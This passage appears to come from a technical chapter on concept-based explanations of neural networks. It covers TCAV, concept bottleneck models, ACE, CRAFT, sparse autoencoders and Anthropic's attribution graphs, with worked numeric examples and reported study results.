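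The derivative describes how the class score would change if the activation moved slightly towards the concept. It can be positive for a photograph without stripes. It can also be close to zero when the stripes were decisive, because the class score can saturate, which is also a problem for input gradients.

### What the significance test establishes

Any two sets of pictures produce a vector, even if both are random, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure. They use a t-test to compare the average score with 0.5, and they halve the usual significance threshold to allow for multiple comparisons. In one layer, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed this test.

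A concept can pass the test and still have little effect. If the scores from 500 runs average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average is more than four standard errors from 0.5, and the concept passes easily. The runs also use the same concept pictures, so similar scores across runs do not show that other pictures of stripes would give a similar result.

Kim and colleagues found that "red" mattered for fire engines and "female" for aprons in two widely used image classifiers. To check the method against an approximately known answer, they also trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them, varying how often the captions were wrong. Each network's accuracy on photographs without captions indicated how much it relied on the picture itself, and the TCAV scores for cabs and cucumbers closely followed this accuracy.

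Another test used a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For grade 1, TCAV gave a fairly high score to a kind of aneurysm that is more typical of grade 2. This fits the model's frequent error of grading mild cases as moderate. A doctor who saw the result said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight.

### Readable is not the same as used

If a classifier can detect a concept in a layer's activations, the layer contains that information, but later layers may ignore it. The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) compares concept vectors with *probing*, which also trains a classifier on activations but usually sorts them into several classes, often linguistic ones such as parts of speech. Neither classifier alone shows whether the model uses what it detects. To test this, TCAV also uses the gradient of the class score. Other methods remove the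 concept and check whether the decision changes. Jacovi and colleagues describe these methods as a response to criticism of probing.

For example, suppose an image's activation is (2, 1) and the concept vector is again (0.6, 0.8). Their dot product is 2, so the analyst subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) and gets (0.8, −0.6), which has a dot product of zero with the concept vector. The analyst then runs the remaining layers on the altered activation.

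If those layers return the first unit's activation as the class score, the score falls from 2 to 0.8, so the model was using something in that direction. If they compute 0.8 times the first unit's activation minus 0.6 times the second's, the score is 1 both before and after, so the model wasn't using that direction, even though the concept is just as readable there as in the first model.

This experiment needs two controls. The first is to move the activation the same distance in random directions, because any large change may disturb the output. The second is to train a new classifier on the altered activations. If the classifier can still detect the concept, some of the information remains in other directions, and an unchanged decision doesn't show that the concept was irrelevant. The altered activation may also be unlike any that a real input produces, as with grey squares on photographs,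 so editing the image itself is a useful second test.

### Choosing the examples

The analyst defines a concept only through pictures, so different pictures can define different concepts. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, using a classifier of scenes such as bedrooms and cornfields. They computed vectors for the same 32 concepts from two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal.

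The concept classifiers worked well on both collections, with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.92 for ADE20k and 0.88 for Pascal. But the two vectors for the same concept were almost at right angles on average, with a cosine similarity of about 0.08. For "rock" the similarity was slightly negative. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the difference between the collections is the cause. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of those in ADE20k.

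Ramaswamy and colleagues found similar differences with a simpler method that predicts the model's output from the labelled objects in each image. For ice hockey arenas, the most important concepts were "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard" with one collection of pictures, but "plaything" and "road" with the other. They recommend using pictures similar to the model's training data.

The choice of counterexamples also affects how well a classifier detects a concept. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained a network to recognise melanoma and built vectors for signs that doctors look for, such as irregular streaks. With random skin images as counterexamples, the concept classifiers were only 50% to 65% accurate, where guessing would score 50%. With images that doctors had labelled as lacking the sign, accuracy rose to 60% to 75%. Classifiers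 for likely shortcuts, such as a ruler in the picture, reached 80% to 90%. An analyst should therefore check the classifier's accuracy on pictures it was not trained on before using a concept vector.

Random counterexamples also leave it unclear what the concept is being compared with. Jacovi and colleagues point out that readers told that "striped fur" mattered may think this means striped rather than plain fur, when the relevant contrast is with dotted fur. Kim and colleagues offer a version of TCAV that makes the contrast explicit. It builds a vector for stripes using dotted and meshed textures as the counterexamples.

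### Entangled concepts

A concept vector can represent more than its name suggests. Suppose a network's layer has two units equal to *L* (low income) and *D* (high debt), and the network then applies the loan formula. An analyst wants to know whether living in a flagged postal area matters to the network's decision. Flagged areas and low incomes coincide in the loan data, so the classifier perfectly separates applicants in flagged areas from the rest with the vector (1, 0), which is also the direction for low income.

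The gradient for every refused applicant is (40, 50), so the directional derivative is 40 and the TCAV score is 1. Removing the concept from the activation changes *L* from 1 to 0, which turns the refusal into an approval, just as occluding her income did. Both tests suggest her address mattered, although the formula never uses it. To separate the two concepts, the analyst again needs cases with only one of them.

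Nicolson and colleagues studied this problem, which they call *entanglement*, with artificial pictures of coloured shapes. When every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally common, only "striped" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores across several layers for the class "striped triangles". When triangles were the only red shapes, "red" also had a high score.

Nicolson and colleagues think the network probably didn't use colour, because it correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles. But in this dataset a red shape is always a triangle, so the network could still have used red as extra evidence without making a mistake. Showing it a red striped square would be a better test.

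Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing the cosine similarity between the vectors for related concepts. The more often "red" and "triangle" occurred together, the more similar their vectors became. Colours that excluded each other often had negative similarities, so the vector for "red" also partly represented "not blue" and "not green". A vector can also encode position, so examples with stripes only on the left of the picture can produce a vector for "stripes on the left".

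### Different layers, different answers

The result can also depend on the layer. In the artificial pictures, the concept "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" in one layer and a negative influence in the next. The classifiers for shapes were more than 93% accurate in every layer, so the analyst had no obvious reason to prefer one layer over another.

Nicolson and colleagues measured how often this happens using a score that is 1 if all layers agree on the direction of a concept's influence and 0 if they are evenly split. If three layers out of four agree, the score is 0.5. The average was 0.841 for the artificial pictures and 0.868 for a network trained on ImageNet photographs. Even splits were rare, at 5.5% of cases for the artificial pictures and 2.1% for the photographs, but the score was 0.5 or less in 23% and 14% of cases, respectively.

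Nicolson and colleagues also explain why vectors in different layers are not interchangeable. Two vectors have the same effect only if adding the first to an earlier layer changes the later layer exactly as adding the second does, for every input. ReLU units prevent this. Adding 1 to a unit's input raises its output by 1 if the input was 2, but has no effect if it was −3. An analyst who tests one layer therefore learns only about that layer's version of the concept. They advise testing several layers, and a report should include any results that disagree.

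### Directions distorted by noise

A classifier can separate two sets of activations very well and still give a poor concept vector, because the weights that best separate the sets have to cancel out unrelated variation, as in the thermometer example.

Suppose stripes raise the first unit's activation by 1, while a photograph's brightness raises both units' activations by the same amount, which varies between photographs. The best way to detect stripes is to subtract the second activation from the first, which gives the direction (1, −1). But adding stripes changes only the first activation, so the true direction is (1, 0).

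If the class score is the first unit plus twice the second, its gradient is (1, 2). The derivative is 1 in the true direction but −0.71 along the classifier's vector, scaled to a length of 1. Under TCAV, stripes would appear to lower the class score in every image, although they always raise it. If the class score depends only on the second unit, stripes have no effect, but under TCAV they would again appear to lower the score.

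Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, propose a pattern-based concept vector as a remedy. They compute it by predicting each unit's activation from the concept label, rather than the label from the activations. For a concept that is either present or absent, the vector is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. In the stripes example, this gives (1, 0) if the two sets of photographs are equally bright on average.

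The experiments tested both kinds of vector on skin photographs with an added timestamp, hand X-rays with raised brightness, and computer-generated birds. In each case, comparing the activations of images with and without the concept gave the true direction. The pattern-based vectors were closer to this direction in every convolutional layer of the network examined. The test somewhat favours these vectors, because both they and the true direction are differences in activation.

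Another experiment used ten classes of artificial bird, each defined by a single part such as a wing or beak. The networks had to use that part, so the TCAV score should be far from 0.5. The score was as far from 0.5 as possible for all three network designs with pattern-based vectors, but for only one with classifier-based vectors. However, the distance from 0.5 would be the same if the defining part counted against its own class.

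Pattern-based vectors do not solve entanglement. In the loan data, the average difference between people inside and outside flagged areas is still (1, 0), the direction for income. Pahde and colleagues also recommend using the classifier's weights to detect whether a concept is present, because the weights better separate examples with the concept from those without it.

### Hard concepts and long lists

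If we say that a model recognised a bathroom by its shower, we assume that the model can recognise showers. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this assumption by training a linear classifier for each of hundreds of concepts on an image network's activations. They scored each classifier by its average precision, which measures how well it ranks images with the concept above images without it, and adjusted the score for how common the concept is.

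The median score was 7.6% for the concepts, compared with 37.5% for the scenes they are used to explain. For a collection of bird photographs, the medians were 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, higher than any of the five concepts in its explanation, which ranged from "toilet" at 39.9% to "screen door" at 9.6%.

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. This rule may be too strict, because a model can combine several weak clues into a strong one. If five independent clues are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 84% of the time. Still, a low score for "shower" is good reason to doubt that the model detected a shower in a particular photograph.

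People have trouble with long lists of concepts too. In a study with 125 online participants, Ramaswamy and colleagues asked one group to mark which concepts appeared in an image, then guess which of four classes the model had predicted. Another group saw example images instead of concepts.

| Explanation | Concepts in the image that people found | Correct guesses of the model's output | Median time per image |
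|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example images | – | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

The extra time spent on longer lists did not improve people's guesses. When participants chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore suggest an upper limit of 32, although some existing methods use more than a thousand. They based the limit on these preferences, as accuracy did not drop suddenly at 32 concepts.

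### Concept bottleneck models

Developers can require a model to use named concepts, rather than search for concepts in it after training. A *concept bottleneck model* has two stages. The first turns the input into a list of concept scores, and the second, usually a weighted sum, predicts the label from those scores alone. A person can read the scores behind a decision and correct any that are wrong.

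Suppose a model calls a scan malignant if 2 × lesion + 1 × irregular border − 1.5 is above zero. It gives one scan a lesion score of 0.1 and a border score of 0.6, for a total of −0.7, so it predicts "benign". A radiologist who can see a lesion changes the first score to 1. The total rises to 1.1 and the prediction changes to "malignant". This shows how the decision depended on the missed lesion, but the model will make the same mistake on the next similar scan because the radiologist corrected only this case.

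Concept scores can also carry information about things other than the named concept, a problem called *leakage*. Suppose malignant scans in the training data often come from a hospital that puts a tag on its images. The first stage could learn to score a lesion 0.9 when the tag is present and 0.8 when it is absent. A reader would take both scores to mean "lesion present", but if the second stage puts its threshold at 0.85, the diagnosis depends on the tag. If a radiologist then changed 0.8 to 1 to confirm the lesion, the prediction would become "malignant", just as if the image had the tag.

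An analyst can check for leakage by rounding every concept score to 0 or 1 and counting how many predictions change. Many changes suggest leakage but don't prove it, because the second stage may have legitimately used the first stage's confidence in each concept.

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) addresses the related problem of models relying on concepts that should not affect the label. Its main example is a classifier that distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds partly by the background. Deleting background concepts such as "beach" and "forest" may not end this reliance, because the remaining concepts can carry some of the same information. After ordinary retraining, one model replaced the deleted concepts with new background ones, including "water" and "bamboo".

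Their method, CBDebug, starts after a person has marked the unwanted concepts, and has three steps before retraining:

1. *Label*: record how strongly each training image activates the unwanted concepts.
2. *Reweight*: give more weight to images that go against the shortcut, such as waterbirds on grass.
3. *Augment*: add unwanted concepts to images that fit the shortcut, for example by pasting a patch of bamboo into a picture of a waterbird on water.

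To set the weights, CBDebug makes a copy of the data with the labels shuffled, which breaks the link between background and bird. It then trains a classifier to estimate the probability *η* that an image's combination of concepts and label comes from the shuffled copy, and uses *η*/(1 − *η*) as the image's weight. Suppose the two kinds of bird are equally common and 90% of each have their usual background. Waterbirds on water make up 45% of the real data but 25% of the shuffled copy, so their weight is 25/45, or 0.56. Waterbirds on land make up 5% of the real data and 25% of the shuffled copy, so their weight is 5. With these weights, the background no longer predicts the label.

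Six people marked unwanted concepts in PIP-Net, a prototype network like ProtoPNet, and in Post-hoc CBM, which scores images against written descriptions. The table gives each model's accuracy on the group of images where it does worst, for the bird images and for MetaShift, another dataset with a known shortcut.

| Method | PIP-Net, birds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc CBM, birds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift |
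|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Deletion only | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Deletion and ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| CBDebug without augmentation | 74.2% | 56.1% | 55.6% | 87.3% |
| CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

CBDebug improved on the original model in all four cases. Its largest gain was 26.1 percentage points, for Post-hoc CBM, but that model still scored close to the 50% expected from guessing between two classes, and its results varied by about 16 points between sessions. Reweighting alone did slightly better than CBDebug for Post-hoc CBM.

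Enouen and Galhotra also let a language model choose the unwanted concepts. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs, accuracy for the worst group rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, while average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. The method depends on someone recognising which concepts are unwanted. It also assumes that an unwanted concept is unwanted for every class, so it cannot directly handle a concept that is a shortcut for one class but proper evidence for another.

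## Extracting concepts from a model's activations

An analyst can test only the concepts she thinks of, and a decision may depend on one nobody suspected. Other methods first extract patterns that recur in the model's activations across many inputs. A person or a language model then names the patterns.

### ACE: clustering pieces of images

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, introduced ACE (automated concept-based explanation), which looks for the concepts behind one class of an image classifier:

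1. Cut about 50 images of the class into segments at three resolutions, with 15, 50 and 80 segments per image, to capture textures, parts and whole objects.
2. Resize each segment to the size the network expects, run it through the network and save its activation at a late layer.
3. Cluster the 7,250 segments by the Euclidean distance between their activations, and discard segments far from the centre of their cluster.
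4. Treat each remaining cluster as a concept and compute its TCAV score for the class.

Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 classes of Inception v3. For basketball photographs, the most important concept was the players' jerseys, not the ball. They looked at 50 of the training images and found a jersey in 48.

The clusters made sense to people. Thirty participants tried to spot the odd one out among six segments, five of which came from the same concept. They succeeded 99% of the time with ACE's concepts and 97% with concepts that people had labelled by hand. Participants agreed less on what to call the concepts. On average, only 56% described a concept with the most common word or a synonym.

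To test whether the network used the concepts, Ghorbani and colleagues removed the five most important ones from 1,000 images. The network then misclassified more than 80% of the images it had previously got right. This is a deletion test, so some of the errors may have occurred because images with missing pieces look strange. In another test, they pasted examples of a class's four top concepts at random positions on a blank background. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network still recognised more than 80% of these collages, which suggests that it needs the parts but not their arrangement.

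### CRAFT: splitting activations into parts

ACE puts each segment in a single cluster, although a segment can show both grass and a wheel. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, instead describe each piece of an image as a mixture of concepts. They take rectangular crops from images that the model assigned to the class, including those it got wrong, and collect the activations in a table *A* with one row per crop. They then look for two smaller tables with no negative entries whose product is as close as possible to *A*:

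minimise ½‖*A* − *UW*ᵀ‖², with *U* ≥ 0 and *W* ≥ 0

Each column of *W* is a concept vector, and each row of *U* lists how much of each concept one crop contains. If a crop's activation is (4, 5) and the concept vectors are (2, 1) and (0, 1), the crop contains 2 units of the first concept and 3 of the second, because 2 × (2, 1) + 3 × (0, 1) = (4, 5).

CRAFT estimates importance by repeatedly multiplying the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1 and recording how the class score varies. A concept's *total Sobol index* is the share of this variation that involves the concept, alone or in combination with others. For example, if two concepts are present in amounts 6 and 3 and the class score is their sum, the variance each one causes is proportional to the square of its amount, 36 or 9. The indices are therefore 0.8 and 0.2, so the first concept gets four times the importance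 of the second although it contributes only twice as much to the score. If the first concept lowered the score by 6 instead, its index would still be 0.8, because the index doesn't show whether a concept raises or lowers the score.

To explain one image, CRAFT calculates how much of each concept the image contains and the gradient of that amount with respect to the pixels. An attribution method such as Grad-CAM turns this gradient into a separate heatmap for each concept. For a photograph of an astronaut on the moon that a network had labelled "shovel", the two most influential concepts were "dirt" and "ski pants". Based on the crops, Fel and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to associate shovels with people clearing snow. Editing the astronaut's trousers would test this interpretation.

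Late layers often blend several concepts into one. When a concept is hard to interpret, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops in which it is strongest and factorises their activations at an earlier layer to find narrower groups. Participants who were asked whether a crop fitted better with the original group or a narrower one chose the narrower one about three times out of four.

Fel and colleagues also measured whether explanations helped people predict a classifier's decisions on new images. They divided participants' accuracy by that of people who had seen no explanations. On a husky-and-wolf classifier that relied on a shortcut, CRAFT scored 1.53, compared with 1.34 for Grad-CAM and 1.15 for ACE. On a leaf classifier, CRAFT scored 1.15 and the plain gradient scored 1.13. For two species of fox, CRAFT scored 0.87, so people did worse with the explanations than without them. No other method helped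 on that task either.

### Do the extracted concepts add up to the output?

*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) tested whether a reader could work out the model's output from such an explanation. Its measure, SURF, multiplies the amount of each concept by its importance, adds the products for each class, and compares the totals with the model's scores for all classes.

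They first checked the measures. A perfect explanation of a network's last layer uses the layer's own weights as its concepts, and random concepts should score worse. One older measure didn't take the importance values into account, so it still gave a perfect faithfulness score when they were random. Another trains a small network of about a million parameters to translate the concepts back into activations. By that measure, the perfect explanation matched the model's top class 9% of the time, while a completely random one matched it 98% of the time. Only SURF ranked the explanations correctly.

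Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare seven methods with five concepts per class. For an object classifier, they measured error as half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's class probabilities and the explanation's. This error is 0 if the two match exactly and 1 if they do not overlap. The best method, a sparse autoencoder, scored 0.195. CRAFT scored 0.878, although its explanation gave the same top class as the model for 90.6% of images. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods was faithful. One likely cause is that most of them derive each class's concepts only from images of that class, and those concepts fit images of other classes badly.

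SURF is a hard test for CRAFT because it multiplies the amount of each concept by its Sobol index, which isn't meant to be used as a multiplier. In the example with an activation of (4, 5), SURF would compute 2 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.2 = 2.2, while the class score is 9. CRAFT's ranking of the concepts could still be correct, but someone who sees only the amounts and the importance values has no obvious way to calculate the class score. SURF also covers only a network's last layer, where the output is a weighted sum of the activations.

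### Sparse autoencoders

In language models, single units of a layer often respond to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is that models represent more concepts than they have units, so each concept is spread over many of them. A sparse autoencoder therefore learns a dictionary with many more directions than the layer has units, and rewrites each activation *x* using only a few:

*aᵢ* = ReLU(*eᵢ* · *x* + *bᵢ*)

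*x̂* = *c* + Σ *aᵢdᵢ*

Here *dᵢ* is a direction in the dictionary, *aᵢ* is how active it is for this input, and *x̂* is the reconstruction. The encoder weights *eᵢ* and the constants *bᵢ* and *c* are learned along with the directions. Training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ *aᵢ*

over a large collection of text. The first term is the *reconstruction error*. The second, called an L1 penalty, makes every active direction costly. The directions have a fixed length of 1, since otherwise training could avoid the penalty by making the *aᵢ* tiny and the directions long.

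The constant *λ* sets the trade-off between error and sparsity. Suppose an activation is (3, 1) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). With *λ* = 0, the best values of *a* are 3 and 1, and the reconstruction is exact. With *λ* = 1, they are 2.5 and 0.5. With *λ* = 2, they are 2 and 0, so only one direction is left to interpret, but the squared error rises to 2.

The penalty has also reduced the first value to 2, although that direction is present at strength 3. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues design a variant to avoid the side effects of the L1 penalty and report a better trade-off between sparsity and error.

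### Labels and their scores

A trained dictionary contains only lists of numbers. To label a direction, an analyst runs a large amount of text through the model and reads the passages in which the direction is most active. She can also look at which next words the direction makes more likely. With thousands or millions of directions, researchers usually have a language model write the labels. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human ones more reliable.

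The passages where a direction is most active can give a misleading impression of what it represents. Ameisen and colleagues used one direction to explain a sentence about Michael Jordan, but it was more active on the word "synergy" than on his name. An analyst should therefore also read passages where the direction is only weakly active.

A common way to score a label is to have a second language model use it to predict where the direction will be active in new passages. The score measures how well the predictions match the actual activations. It shows whether the label describes when the direction is active, but not whether the direction affects the output.

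Averages of these scores can also mislead, as Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out in 2025. Suppose nine directions are each active on one token in a thousand and have label scores of 0.9, while a tenth is active on one token in ten and scores 0.3. The plain average is 0.84. Weighting each direction by how often it is active lowers the average to 0.35, which better reflects what a reader will find when looking up a sentence's active directions.

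### From directions to one decision

For a single input, the contribution of direction *i* to an output score is

*aᵢ* × (*dᵢ* · *g*)

where *g* is the gradient of the score with respect to the layer's activation. The first factor is how active the direction is, and the second is the effect on the score of each unit of activity. The products are exact if the score is a weighted sum of the activations. If there are nonlinear layers in between, they are an approximation that can fail through saturation, as gradient times input does for pixels.

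Suppose a model scores messages for fraud, and one layer adds 10 points to one message's score. The autoencoder finds two active, labeled directions.

| Part of the activation | Activity | Effect per unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "asks for payment" | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| "mentions a bank" | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Unexplained remainder | – | – | 3 |
| Whole layer | – | – | 10 |

The two labelled directions account for 70% of the layer's contribution. The unexplained 30% is three times as large as the contribution of "mentions a bank", and a report that left it out and rescaled the labelled directions to 86% and 14% would wrongly look complete. If the other layers contribute nothing and the model flags messages that score above 8, the two labelled directions are not enough to explain why it flagged this one.

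The remainder is also a net figure, so it could combine one unlabelled influence that adds 8 points with another that subtracts 5. The explanation can therefore miss important influences even when the remainder is close to zero.

### Attribution graphs

A list of directions in one layer does not show how the model computed them. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published a method that traces an output back through many layers. Ameisen and colleagues describe the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models.

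The first step is to build a *replacement model*. A transformer's attention layers alternate with blocks of ordinary units called MLPs, which process each token separately. The replacement model substitutes a *cross-layer transcoder* for the MLPs. The transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single activation. Each of its units, called *features*, reads from one layer and can write to all later ones.

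For an 18-layer test model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features. Ameisen and colleagues tested it on tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement model's top prediction matched the original's for half of these tokens. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they used a transcoder with 30 million features. An average of 235 features were active per token, and the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%.

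A replacement that often gives a different answer can't explain the original model's answer. So for each prompt, the researchers add an *error term* at every layer and token, equal to the difference between the original MLP's output and the transcoder's. They also copy the attention weights from the original model and hold them fixed. The corrected replacement then produces exactly the same output as the original model. Because the error terms guarantee this match, it isn't evidence that the explanation is right.

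The *attribution graph* shows the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the possible outputs, connected by arrows. The strength of an arrow is the activity of the feature it starts from, multiplied by the weight between the arrow's two ends. If a "Dallas" feature has an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature, the arrow has a strength of 2. The strengths of the arrows into a feature add up to its input. Software then removes the weakest parts of the graph, which typically leaves a tenth of the features and error terms but about 80% of the explained behaviour. The researchers label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

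One of the published prompts is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas". The "Texas" features combine with features for "capital" to activate a group of features that makes the output "Austin" more likely. A more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" is also active.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by changing features in the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features became less active, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. They then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered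 "Sacramento". This last test is the most convincing, because the graph predicted a specific new answer.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes. Even the successful graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. Error terms have no inputs in the graph, so the trace stops wherever one is important. The graphs also hold the attention weights fixed, so they can't show why the model moved information from one word to another.

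The replacement model may also reach the same output as the original by different steps. Ameisen and colleagues changed features in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The transcoder can also hide steps. Given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with a separate transcoder for each layer showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer version merged these steps into a shorter path that is easier to read but may be less faithful to the original model.

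Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library that produces such graphs for popular models with published parameters, so researchers outside Anthropic can check them on other models.

### Are the extracted concepts the model's own?

Different sets of concepts can often describe the same activations equally well. Suppose a layer produces only the activations (2, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 1). The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) can be combined in non-negative amounts to give these activations exactly, but so can (2, 1) and (1, 2). Fel and colleagues acknowledge that CRAFT's factorisation is generally not unique. A sparsity penalty narrows the choice, but an autoencoder's training starts from random numbers and its loss has many low points. Two runs can therefore produce different dictionaries, and a concept that appears in only one of them is weak evidence about the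 model.

An accurate label also doesn't show that the model learned the concept. In a language model with random parameters, the activation for "Dallas" differs from the activation for "Paris" because the two words enter the network as different lists of numbers. An autoencoder trained on those activations could find a direction that is active only on "Dallas". Labeling that direction "Dallas" would be accurate, even though the structure came from the text and the network had learned nothing about cities.

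In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial data with known true directions. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. Real activations may have a different structure, but their true directions are unknown, so nobody can make the same comparison.

The sparsity penalty can distort concepts. Suppose (1, 0) stands for "animal" and (0, 1) for whatever distinguishes cats from other animals, so a text about a cat has the activation (1, 1). Using both directions gives a penalty of 2*λ*. A single "cat" direction of (0.71, 0.71) reproduces the activation with an activity of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41*λ*. Training therefore favours a "cat" direction that includes the animal part, and the "animal" direction is inactive on texts about cats. Researchers call this *absorption*. In *splitting*, a related problem, a larger dictionary replaces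 a broad concept with several narrow ones. In both cases, an analyst who sees no activity for "animal" may wrongly conclude that the model did not represent the cat as an animal.

Smith and colleagues tested whether autoencoders could help detect harmful requests. They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on prompts from other sources, including new kinds of *jailbreak*, text meant to get round a model's safeguards. An ordinary linear classifier on the activations was almost perfect, even on the new prompts. A classifier that used a single autoencoder direction couldn't even fit the training data. With about 20 directions, it did well on prompts similar to the training data but clearly worse on new ones.

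Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear classifier using the reconstructed activations also did worse than one using the originals, so the autoencoder had discarded information relevant to the task. In an explanation of one decision, that information would be in the remainder.

The autoencoder did help Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their data, where harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting details. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results on this kind of problem with simple methods that need no autoencoder. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write that they repeatedly saw early advantages for autoencoders disappear once they looked hard for a strong alternative.

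Smith and colleagues also cite a negative result for *steering*, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations. The result comes from Wu and colleagues, who created the AxBench benchmark. Based on these results and their own, the DeepMind team gave autoencoder research a lower priority, though they still consider autoencoders useful for investigating puzzling behaviour.

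### Replies and later work

In an online discussion of the DeepMind results, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that the test did not measure whether autoencoders find the right concepts. Even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not produce a better classifier than one trained directly on labelled examples of the target. He thought a fairer test would let a person read each direction's label and decide which directions a classifier may use.

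Marks and colleagues had done this with a classifier that inferred people's occupations from their biographies and relied partly on gender. They removed the directions related to gender without needing data that separated gender from occupation. Marks concedes that deleting certain words was later found to work well on the same task, so the success was less impressive than it first seemed.

A member of the DeepMind team replied that the size of the gap still mattered. Either the model does not represent "harmful intent" as a concept, or the autoencoder failed to find it, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two. If the model lacks the concept, the failure is only weak evidence against autoencoders as explanations, because an explanation should describe the concepts a model has, even when they differ from the ones people want to detect.

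Both sides of the argument see a role for autoencoders in suggesting hypotheses. Marks accepts that autoencoders are closer to clustering than to a method for discovering a model's "true" directions, but he thinks approximate descriptions can still be useful. For an analyst explaining a decision, a labelled direction is therefore a hypothesis to test before reporting it as a reason.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) presents the Jacobian lens, a tool that identifies concepts that an activation makes the model ready to put into words. According to the summary in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the tool measures the activation's causal effect on later outputs, averaged over many contexts. Its labels therefore depend on the activation's effects, whereas an autoencoder's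 labels often come from the texts that activate a direction.

Gurnee and colleagues argue that these concepts form a small, privileged set that the model can report and use flexibly in reasoning, while most of its processing happens outside it. They compare this with *global workspace theory*, an account of which brain activity is consciously accessible. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains the comparison for general readers. The company also invited comments from neuroscientists who developed the theory.

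An explanation can use the method without settling that comparison, but the method's design limits it in two ways. The lens would miss processing that the model never puts into words, and a decision may depend on such processing. An effect averaged over many contexts can also differ from the effect in the case under study, just as a TCAV score for a whole class can have the wrong sign for one image.

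### Checks before reporting an extracted concept

The analyst should measure the remainder by its effect on the output, because a small reconstruction error can have a large effect. Suppose the activation is (10, 1), the reconstruction is (10, 0), and the output is ten times the second number. The squared error is about 1% of the activation's squared length, but the output falls from 10 to 0. To test a reconstruction, the analyst can run the model with it in place of the original activation. If the decision changes, the labelled directions don't explain it.

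An intervention tests whether a direction has its supposed effect on the output. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) describes two versions, adding a tiny amount of the concept to the activation or removing it entirely, and measures the change in the output. In the fraud example, removing "asks for payment" while keeping the remainder should lower the layer's contribution from 10 to 4. If the model's score hardly changes, later layers may have compensated, or the calculated contribution may be wrong. As with concept vectors, equally large changes in random directions serve as a control. Removal can produce an unrealistic activation, so a useful second test replaces the direction's activity with its value from another real input, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Oakland.

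For a random-network control, the analyst trains a second autoencoder with the same settings and text, using activations from a copy of the model with random parameters. Whoever labels the directions should not know which model they came from. If the labels score equally well for both models, the scores are not evidence that the trained model learned the concepts. The analyst can also retrain the autoencoder on the trained model with several random seeds to see which directions reappear.

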